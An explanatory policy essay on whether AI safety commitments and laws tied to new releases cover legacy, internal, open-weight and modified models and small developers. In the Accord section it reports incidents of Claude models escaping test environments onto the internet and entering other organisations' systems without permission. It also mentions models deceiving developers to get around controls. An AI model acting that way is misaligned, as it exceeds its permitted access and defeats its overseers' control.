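# Whether AI safety rules tied to new releases reach existing systems and small developers

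## How a safety commitment can be tied to a new release

AI safety rules are meant to stop advanced AI models from causing serious harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Some are laws with penalties, and others are voluntary commitments that companies sign publicly and can abandon without breaking the law. Both usually include duties to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish the results, protect the model from theft, and report accidents.

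Many AI safety rules have a release trigger, meaning that a developer's duty begins when it makes a new model available. This is useful because a launch has a date that outsiders can check, and because the developer can still change the model or hold it back beforehand. But a model already on sale when the rule began (an existing model, or legacy model) may never be launched again, and a model that a company keeps for its own staff may never be launched at all. Rules for data centres, the buildings in which companies train and run their models, raise the same difficulty when they apply only to new construction.

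### Models, systems and training compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer adjusts during training until the model does some task well, such as predicting the next piece of a text. A system is the product built around the model. A chatbot service, for example, combines a model with standing instructions, filters, a search tool and user accounts. A company can change the system every week without changing the weights, for instance by giving the chatbot access to a customer's email. A rule about new models would not cover that change, even if the change made the product more dangerous.

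Deployment means putting a model or system to use. The users are usually outsiders, but a developer can also deploy a model among its own researchers, and whether this counts as deployment under a rule depends on the rule's wording. Release is narrower and means making the model available to people outside the company. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, so it can add a safeguard or shut the model off years later. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and any company with enough hardware can host it for customers.

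Lawmakers often sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, long before anyone can test what the model is able to do. The common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than an English word. The six comes from counting what happens to each parameter for each token. One multiplication and one addition go into the model's prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards costs about twice as much, so four more operations. Many large models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and for these the formula takes the active parameters and ignores the rest.

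Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 10% below 10^26, the compute threshold in several American state laws. Using 34 trillion tokens instead would raise the estimate to 1.02 × 10^26, above the threshold, but the model would probably have much the same abilities. The estimate is also rough, because it leaves out some of the compute used to process long texts. Later rounds of training, in which the model generates many trial answers and learns from the good ones, need a separate count.

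### The four parts of a rule

Suppose a law requires companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety report before releasing a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, starting on 1 January 2027. The revenue threshold determines which companies the law covers, and the compute threshold determines which models count. The release triggers the duty to publish, and the start date determines when the law begins to apply. Each of these four conditions can leave gaps in the law's coverage.

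The invented law's revenue limit exempts every company below it, however capable the company's model. The state laws use similar limits for some of their duties. A voluntary commitment covers only the companies that sign it. A rule is entity-based if its scope depends on features of the company rather than of a single model. The invented law is a mixture, because its scope depends on both. It also binds only developers, so a cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model does not have to file a report.

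A compute threshold misses any model that performs well despite using less training compute. Drafters can instead set a capability test, such as "as capable as the best models available", but then somebody has to measure capability, and the standard rises whenever a better model appears.

When a release triggers the duty, a developer could use a new model inside the company for a year and have no duty during that time. It could also sell one model for five years and report only once, before the first sale. If the developer keeps changing the model, its duties depend on whether the law treats an update as a new release. Drafters could instead tie the duty to the start of training, an accident, or a calendar date, which would make the duty recur whether or not the company has released anything.

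The start date excludes earlier releases. A model on sale in December 2026 stays outside the invented law even if millions of people keep using it. Lawmakers sometimes write such an exemption explicitly as a grandfather clause, which can be permanent or temporary. The EU, for example, gave general-purpose models already on the market a later deadline. The invented law has no such clause, but it still exempts older models because it covers only "new" ones. A look-back date instead extends a law to releases from a chosen past date onward.

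A model has to meet all four conditions before anyone must report on it, so loosening one may have very little effect. If the legislature dropped the revenue limit, a small company's 2025 model still wouldn't require a report, because the company released it too early.

### Six test cases

The six examples below are invented, but a drafter has to expect situations like them. "Cut-off" means the date the rule takes effect or the date the companies signed.

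- The older closed model. Its developer put it on sale before the cut-off and still sells access to it, alongside newer models. The developer holds the weights and could withdraw it tomorrow.
- The older open-weight model. Its developer published the weights before the cut-off. Several unrelated companies now host it for paying customers.
- The small lab. It has $50 million in yearly revenue and has trained a model above 10^26 operations, with money from investors.
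- The efficient lab. Its model comes close to the best available with far less compute: 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which the formula puts at 3.6 × 10^24, about one twenty-eighth of the threshold.
- The internal model. Its developer has not released it and may never do so, but staff use it every day to write code and run experiments.
- The old data centre. Its owner built it before the cut-off and keeps it running, perhaps with newer chips than it opened with.

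The older open-weight model is harder to cover than the closed one because even a rule that names it must apply to someone who can comply. The developer no longer controls the copies, and the hosts did not train the model. The same four questions apply to the data-centre case: which owners the rule covers, which facilities it covers, what event triggers it (a permit, a grid connection), and from what date it applies.

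### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A scope clause near the top of the White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), says that where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of what a model would have to surpass.

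When the companies signed, the promises about particular models applied to no model that anyone could buy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), read the clause the same way, telling clients that the commitments covered only the next generation of models. The public presentation was broader, with a headline promise to test AI systems before their release. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, put that promise next to the clause that narrows it.

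The word "current" can mean two things. If it refers to July 2023, the commitment's scope has widened every year, since any serious new model now outperforms GPT-4. If it refers to the day of each release, the commitment covers only a model that beats everything else on the market, and a company in second place could release models for years without having to test them. The list of named models supports the first reading. Under either reading, the commitment doesn't cover GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

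Only some of the promises in the document depend on a release. The companies promised to have internal and outside experts test "major public releases of new models within scope", and to publish reports on new significant releases. They also promised to guard the unreleased weights of models in scope against hackers and insiders, a duty that covers internal models before any launch. The promise to mark AI-generated images and sound covers only publicly available systems that a company introduces after it has developed the marking technology, so earlier systems are exempt. The promises to share information about risks and fund safety research don't depend on any particular model.

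Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The second text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the most advanced model the signing company itself has produced. The September clause therefore applies to a company well behind the leaders as soon as it improves on its own best model, whereas the July clause would not have applied until it overtook the whole industry. A cheaper, slightly weaker version of that best model still falls outside the September clause, however many people use it.

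### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the sixteen original signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver and Samsung Electronics. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), bringing the total to twenty.

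The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable and monitor how close a model comes to them. If they could not keep the risk below a threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. The commitment to assess risk therefore applies at launch, but also before and after it. Each organisation also promised to publish a safety framework, its written plan for handling severe risks, by the next summit, in France in February 2025, whether or not it had a model to launch.

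A model already in use in May 2024 could fall within the commitments, which was impossible under the July 2023 clause. But the commitments cover only frontier AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that was at the frontier in 2024 no longer matches the best of 2026, so on a plain reading the commitments no longer cover it, even if nobody has changed or withdrawn it. Its dangerous abilities, if it had any, are the same as before. The argument that it adds little risk, because anyone seeking to misuse a model could use a better one, holds only if its safeguards are no weaker than those on the better models.

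The commitments are also vague about what a company should do if a model it has already deployed turns out to be too dangerous. They include processes to "further develop and deploy" only if the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could reasonably take this to mean that it must stop selling the model, but the commitments contain no express duty to withdraw it.

### The White House Accord of 2026

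On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The company signatories were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Elon Musk (xAI). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

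The one-page text sets out four layers of control. In the first, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends) "during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work, and in the third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. In the fourth, a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

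The Accord's duty applies to a company "training and deploying frontier models" for as long as it does so, and does not depend on a new release, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The first layer refers to a company's "models", without "new" or "frontier". Read literally, that includes a three-year-old model still on sale. On that reading, the Accord is the only one of the three voluntary texts that covers older closed models regardless of how they compare with their rivals. But a company could argue that the monitoring covers only frontier models, because the four layers are introduced with a reference to companies that train and deploy them. Older models would then be excluded, as they are under the Seoul definition. The Accord does not define "frontier", so its text cannot settle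 the dispute.

An order Trump signed in June encourages developers to give the federal government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to an advanced model before its release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Because the access period is tied to the release, it never begins if a company never releases the model, and a model already on sale has no pre-release period left.

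The Accord is broad, but its wording is very weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, points out that the companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers. The official would have struck both words from any CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a sentence. The companies say they "will" do something only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted in Nautilus's *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, objected that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are neither defined nor measured. A company can easily promise to monitor every model at all times if it alone decides what counts as monitoring.

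The Accord had no deadlines when it was signed. The first came on 3 December 2026, after officials met with the companies, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports them from the White House statement. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet. These deadlines apply whether or not a company releases a new model. They do not specify which models the auditor will examine, and until the first audits we cannot tell whether older models will get any attention in practice.

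### The six cases under the three texts

The table applies each text's wording to the test cases. All three texts are voluntary, so "inside" means only that a signatory has promised something about the model.

| Test case | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older closed model | Outside | Inside while it matches the best models | Inside on a literal reading |
| Older open-weight model | Outside | Inside for its developer while it matches the best; no duty on hosts | Unclear for its developer; no duty on hosts as such |
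| Small lab | Outside unless it signed | Outside unless it signed | Outside; not among the six |
| Efficient lab | If it signed: outside under the July text, inside under the September text once it beats its own best model | If it signed: inside only if its model matches the best | Outside; not among the six |
| Internal model | Protection of weights, if more powerful than the clause requires | Inside if it matches the best models | Inside during training; later internal use unclear |
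| Old data centre | No duty about facilities | No duty about facilities | No duty about facilities |

None of the three texts contains a revenue limit or a compute threshold, so whether the commitments apply to the small lab and the efficient lab depends almost entirely on whether they sign. A company that expects a promise to be costly can decline. The Accord does say that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), noted that far more companies deploy models than train them, and considered it an open question whether any companies that only deploy models will adopt the Accord. Some of these companies host the older open-weight model. Even if its original developer signs, that developer has no practical way to monitor copies on other companies' machines.

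The choice of trigger has so far mattered most visibly for internal models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the Accord. A duty that begins at launch does not cover accidents during earlier testing, whereas controls "during training" at least apply at the right time, if a company counts its test runs as part of training.

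The closest thing to a duty for an old data centre is in the 2023 commitments, where the companies promised to store and handle unreleased model weights in "an appropriately secure environment". That promise applies wherever the weights are kept, regardless of the data centre's age.

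## When a changed model counts as a new one

After releasing a model, developers continue to train it, correct faults, connect it to other software and sometimes ship a better version under the same name. A law that imposes duties at release therefore has to distinguish an update from a new model. If no update counted as new, a company could report on a model once and then improve it for years without reporting again, but if every update counted, it might have to report every week.

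California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require a report on "substantially modified" models, but the laws don't define the term. The EU treats a developer's later changes as part of the same model and relies on duties that continue for the model's whole life, but it has a numerical test for changes by other companies.

### The release clauses in three states

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. In nearly identical wording, all three require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model that is either new or "substantially modified". A frontier model is a general-purpose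 model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Under these laws, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for development or testing. Use by the developer's own staff doesn't count as deployment, so a model used only internally never triggers a transparency report, however often the developer changes it.

Most companies have to report only the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to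 more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The public therefore loses very little information when a small lab skips the report on an update, but may not learn that a model has become more dangerous when a large developer does.

A developer that signs up a customer for the older closed model in 2027 fits the definition of deploying, because it is making a frontier model available to a third party. But the model isn't new, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes a substantial change to the model.

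### What "substantially modified" means

None of the three statutes defines the phrase. Each leaves the question to large developers, which must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also state how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

This is weaker than a legal definition but has some force. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and in California the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company writes that it will publish a new report whenever a model's score on a biological-weapons test rises by ten points, officials can hold it to that. But the laws set no minimum standard, so the company could instead write that it will use its judgement. A developer can also change its criterion later if it publishes the revised framework and a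 justification within 30 days. Developers below the revenue limit don't have to write a framework, so the small lab must publish reports on substantial modifications but doesn't have to say what it counts as one.

Illinois's release clause has no start date of its own, so it applies from 1 January 2027 with the rest of the act. The framework, where a developer would explain its criterion, isn't due until a year later, on 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes. This gap probably matters little in practice, because a large developer should already have a framework for California. The firm regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

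A state agency could define "substantially modified". New York's act sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the office's rulemaking power as broad. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the legislature did not include "substantially modified" among those terms.

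### Duties that do not wait for a release

Several other duties in the same laws apply to a developer's frontier models whether or not the developer has just released or changed one. The definition of a frontier model has no date in it, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2025 is still a frontier model in 2027, and these duties cover it.

A large frontier developer must write and follow a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", which includes the older ones. The framework has to describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, responds to incidents and manages the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework at least once a year, but the clause doesn't require it to retest each older model. A framework could deal almost entirely with upcoming models and still meet the wording, as long as it covers the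 older ones in some way.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

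The laws define reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. An older model could therefore become much easier to misuse, for example because someone publishes a reliable way around its safeguards, without its developer having to report anything.

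Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives officials some view of the internal model, which the release clause does not cover. Frontier developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models, old or new, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. New York and Illinois also require a large developer to register before it can "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, and a company that still sells an older model is operating it.

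The older closed model is therefore partly covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer has to include it in the framework and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to publish anything about that model. Coverage of the older open-weight model is weaker. Its developer has the same duties, but may never find out about an incident on a machine that another company runs. That company has no duty to report, because companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

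Illinois's wording could create another gap. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, but Illinois uses "trains". A company that trained one such model in 2025 and has since stopped might argue that it no longer qualifies. The argument looks weak to me, because the act gives developers duties about models they already have.

### Successive versions of a model in the EU

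The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than the states do. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, which the act calls the provider, must assess and reduce these risks.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to develop the model further, before or after putting it on the market, counts as part of the same model, even if the result has a new name or version number. If a provider releases a model in March and an improved version built on the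 same pre-training run in September, the Commission counts them as one model.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider that modified its own model using more than a third of the original training compute would have created a new, distinct model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. For example, if a provider trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would have been 2 × 10^25. Adding 2.5 × 10^25 operations of later training would therefore have created a new model under the draft, but under the final text it is still the same model.

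Under a law triggered only by releases, that change would have opened a very large gap. It matters less in the EU because many duties last as long as the model. The provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, which would presumably include a major update. The provider must also keep track of its compute. If later training takes a model from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 operations, for example, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

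This approach also has drawbacks. Because the provider does not have to publish a new report, the public gets no clear sign that a model has changed. The Commission also decides which deadline applies to a model partly by its age, and an old model does not become new when its provider keeps developing it. The guidelines are not binding. They set out how the Commission intends to enforce the act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

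### When another company makes the change

In the EU, a company that trains someone else's model further (a downstream modifier) can become a provider itself, with its own duties. The basic test, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This test is separate from the one for "significant changes" to high-risk AI systems.

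Since few companies could apply such a test with any confidence, the Commission added a number. A modifier should expect to count as a provider if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute:

line for the modifier = original training compute ÷ 3

For an original model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25, twice the compute at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. Only a company with a great deal of hardware could reach it. An ordinary business adapting a model to its own documents would use a tiny fraction of that compute.

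Many modifiers can't find out how much compute went into the original model because its developer keeps the figure secret. For them, the guidelines set a fixed threshold, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* reports is a third of 10^25 if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise. If the developer of the model above had kept its compute secret, the modifier's threshold would fall from 2 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24, one sixth as high. A modifier could therefore face extra legal duties only because the original developer chose not to disclose its compute.

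The one-third rule can also bring an older model under the act sooner. Under the interpretation in Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), if a third party has significantly changed a legacy model since 2 August 2025, the rules apply to that third party for the modification. The original provider can make the same change without its model counting as new.

California and New York, by contrast, count a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the 10^26 threshold. A modifier that spends 2 × 10^25 operations on somebody else's frontier model has no duties under either law, whatever the change does. This makes the states more lenient than the EU for most models. The states are stricter when the original model took more than 3 × 10^26 operations, because the EU's one-third threshold is then higher than 10^26.

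### How SB 1047 would have treated derivative models

California's legislature had passed a more detailed rule in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced another covered model and taken on a developer's duties.

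Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill therefore made someone responsible for nearly every version of a model, including one given new tools but no further training. Supporters of open-weight models opposed the bill partly because it made developers responsible for copies they cannot control.

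SB 1047 set its threshold for modifications at 3 × 10^25 operations, 30% of its 10^26 threshold for original models. For an original just above 10^26 operations, this was close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original's compute. The gap widens for larger models because SB 1047's threshold was fixed. For an original trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, the EU threshold is 2 × 10^26, while SB 1047's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25, or 5% of the original's compute.

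SB 53 dropped all of this. It has no category for derivatives, and it covers a company that modifies someone else's model only if that company has used enough compute to qualify as a frontier developer itself.

### Six changes to a model

The table shows how these rules apply to six changes. The first five start from a model already above the relevant threshold, and the last starts at 9 × 10^25 operations. The entries in the state column apply when the developer makes the change itself and offers the result to customers.

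| Change | New transparency report under the state laws? | EU, if the provider makes the change | EU, if another company makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Only if "substantial" | Same model | A new provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute; possibly below that |
| New system prompt | Probably not | Same model | No training compute, so below the line |
| Added tools | Unclear | Same model | No training compute, so below the line |
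| Longer reasoning budget | Unclear | Same model | No training compute, so below the line |
| Continuous small updates | Depends on which version is the comparison | Same model | Depends on whether the updates count together |
| Reinforcement learning from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Same model, already above 10^25 | Below the line of 3 × 10^25 |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It can make a model better at writing contracts or stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and removing refusals may take very little compute. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, a fine-tune that used 10^23 would use 1/200 of the compute set by the EU's one-third threshold. It could still count under the EU's basic test if it significantly increased systemic risk, since the threshold is only an indicator. In the states, such a fine-tune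 by the model's own developer would seem to be a substantial modification on any sensible reading. If another company did it, the release clause would not apply.

A system prompt is a chatbot's standing instructions. Changing it doesn't alter the model's weights, and most people wouldn't call the result a new version of the model. The California and New York statutes are less clear, because they define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", and a system ordinarily includes its instructions. But all three states define a frontier model by its training, which a prompt doesn't affect. A business that writes its own prompt for a model it rents isn't a frontier developer in any case.

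Tools are harder to classify, because they can make a product more dangerous without changing the model's weights. The state laws partly address this. Their definition of deploying includes making a model available for combination with other software, and harm from such a combination can count as a catastrophic risk if the model materially contributed to it. But the release clause depends on whether the developer has modified the model, and adding a tool may not count as modifying it. An older California law on training data, summarised in the legislature's digest of SB 53, covers a substantial modification to a "system or service". The release clause would have covered tools much more clearly with that wording.

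A reasoning budget is the amount of text a model may generate while working through a problem before it answers. Raising the budget can help the model solve harder problems without changing its weights. A larger budget uses more compute each time someone asks a question, but the laws count only the compute used in training. A large increase should require a new report if "substantially" refers to what the model can do, but no increase would require one if it refers to the weights.

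Continuous updates make it unclear which earlier version a new one should be compared with. Suppose a developer updates a model every week, and each update raises its success rate on a hacking test by 1% of the previous value. A rate of 20% would become about 34% after a year. No single update would look substantial compared with the one before it, but the change over the year clearly would be. The state laws don't settle whether to compare an update with last week's version or with the last version that had a report. The EU avoids the problem for a provider's own updates, because the provider has to keep assessing the model anyway.

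The sixth change has the clearest answer. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, releases it, and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The state laws count later training toward the original total, so the updated model reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. Because the earlier version was not one, the update counts as a new frontier model, and the developer must produce a report however small the improvement. The earlier version stays outside the laws even if the company keeps selling it.

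The answer changes if the original is an open-weight model and a different company does the reinforcement learning. The result still counts as a frontier model, because it has taken more than 10^26 operations in total. But neither company has used that many, so under the California and New York definitions neither is a frontier developer because of this model, and nobody would have any duties for it.

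### Vague standards and fixed numbers

The main argument against "substantially modified" is that it rewards developers for making many small updates. A company that wants to avoid publishing a risk assessment can divide one large improvement into twenty releases and call each one maintenance. The company also chooses the criterion, runs the tests and decides whether the result requires a report. The California legislature said in its findings for SB 53 that developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Letting each large developer set its own criterion does not fit well with that aim.

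The usual objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it is easier to avoid than a vague standard. If the threshold is 2 × 10^25, a company can stop at 1.9 × 10^25. Two companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 1.5 × 10^25, and both stay below the threshold if each counts only its own work. A compute threshold also misses every change that needs no training, including tools and longer reasoning. Under a vague standard, a company can never be sure that a change is too small to count, so a cautious one will publish when in doubt.

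I think the reply is right about compute, but stopping just below the threshold is a small part of the problem, because very few modifiers will use anywhere near a third of the compute behind a frontier model. The larger weakness is that compute is a poor measure of how much a change matters. The clearest example is a fine-tune that removes a model's refusals, which takes little compute. A compute threshold does have the clear advantage of letting an ordinary business tell in a minute that the rule doesn't apply to it. The EU keeps that advantage by using the threshold as an indicator with a broader test behind it, although companies near the threshold lose some certainty.

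The case for a vague standard depends on companies being cautious, and their incentives are mixed. Publishing takes little extra work, since the state laws accept a system card, the technical document that developers often release with a major model. Companies also like to advertise their improvements, and one that has just announced its best model yet would struggle to argue that nothing substantial had changed. The incentives are weaker for updates that companies don't advertise and outsiders can't easily detect. The fines are also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

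A third approach would depend on whether the model has become more capable or more dangerous. SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, waives certain requirements if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks from a model it has already evaluated. This test would cover changes that come from tools and longer reasoning as well as from training, if the courts read "model" broadly enough. But it relies on the developer's own forecast, which must be made before running the tests that might prove it wrong.

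SB 3444 gets the comparison right because its baseline is a model that the developer has evaluated. The three state laws could do the same by comparing each update with the last version that had a published report. Weekly improvements would then add up until they became substantial, and a company would gain very little by splitting a large update into twenty parts. The developer would still have to test the model regularly, including in months when it released nothing, to know when the changes had become substantial.

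## Grandfather clauses for AI already in use

If a developer never changes a product, a test for modifications will never apply to it, so lawmakers have to decide separately how a new rule treats AI that people already use. They can exempt it permanently, exempt it until someone modifies it enough, set a catch-up deadline that gives the developer extra time to comply, or apply the rule immediately.

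EU law has examples of all four, most of them in *Article 111* of the EU AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the article's dates when it came into force on 27 July 2026.

### The dates in Article 111

Article 111 treats general-purpose models differently from high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it helps make decisions in certain sensitive fields, such as hiring, education and migration (Annex III of the act), or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). The table follows the consolidated text (the act with all its amendments merged in) as reproduced in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The two cut-offs for high-risk systems come from the Omnibus itself.

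| What already exists | On the market or in use before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two cut-offs | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
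| AI components of the EU's large border, visa and police databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
| Systems involved in a banned practice | No cut-off | Bans apply from 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for two new ones |

Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance, and must do so even if they never change the models. Providers of newer models had no such delay. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to request that they recall a model from the market.

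The deadline also depends on when a model first counted as on the market, which can happen without a public release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for third parties. An internal model that writes the code for a company's commercial software might qualify, but one that only runs experiments probably wouldn't.

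Older high-risk systems get a more generous rule, since the act applies to them only after a significant design change. Article 111 gives the cut-off only as "the date of application of Chapter III", and different parts of that chapter apply from different dates, the earliest in August 2025. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Omnibus, make the intention fairly clear by giving 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 for the main high-risk requirements. Law firms use the same dates, including Orrick in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

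Providers have a duty to mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. Providers of older systems got four extra months, justified in the recitals as time to adapt without disrupting the market. The delay does not cover the act's other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Providers of older chatbots therefore had to ensure from 2 August 2026 that users were told they were talking to a machine.

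Article 111 has no unconditional permanent exemption, although a high-risk system is nearly exempt if its provider doesn't modify it. The clearest permanent exemption is in the Commission's guidelines and covers only one requirement. According to the summary in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the provider of an older general-purpose model doesn't have to retrain it, or make it "unlearn" particular data, where that isn't feasible.

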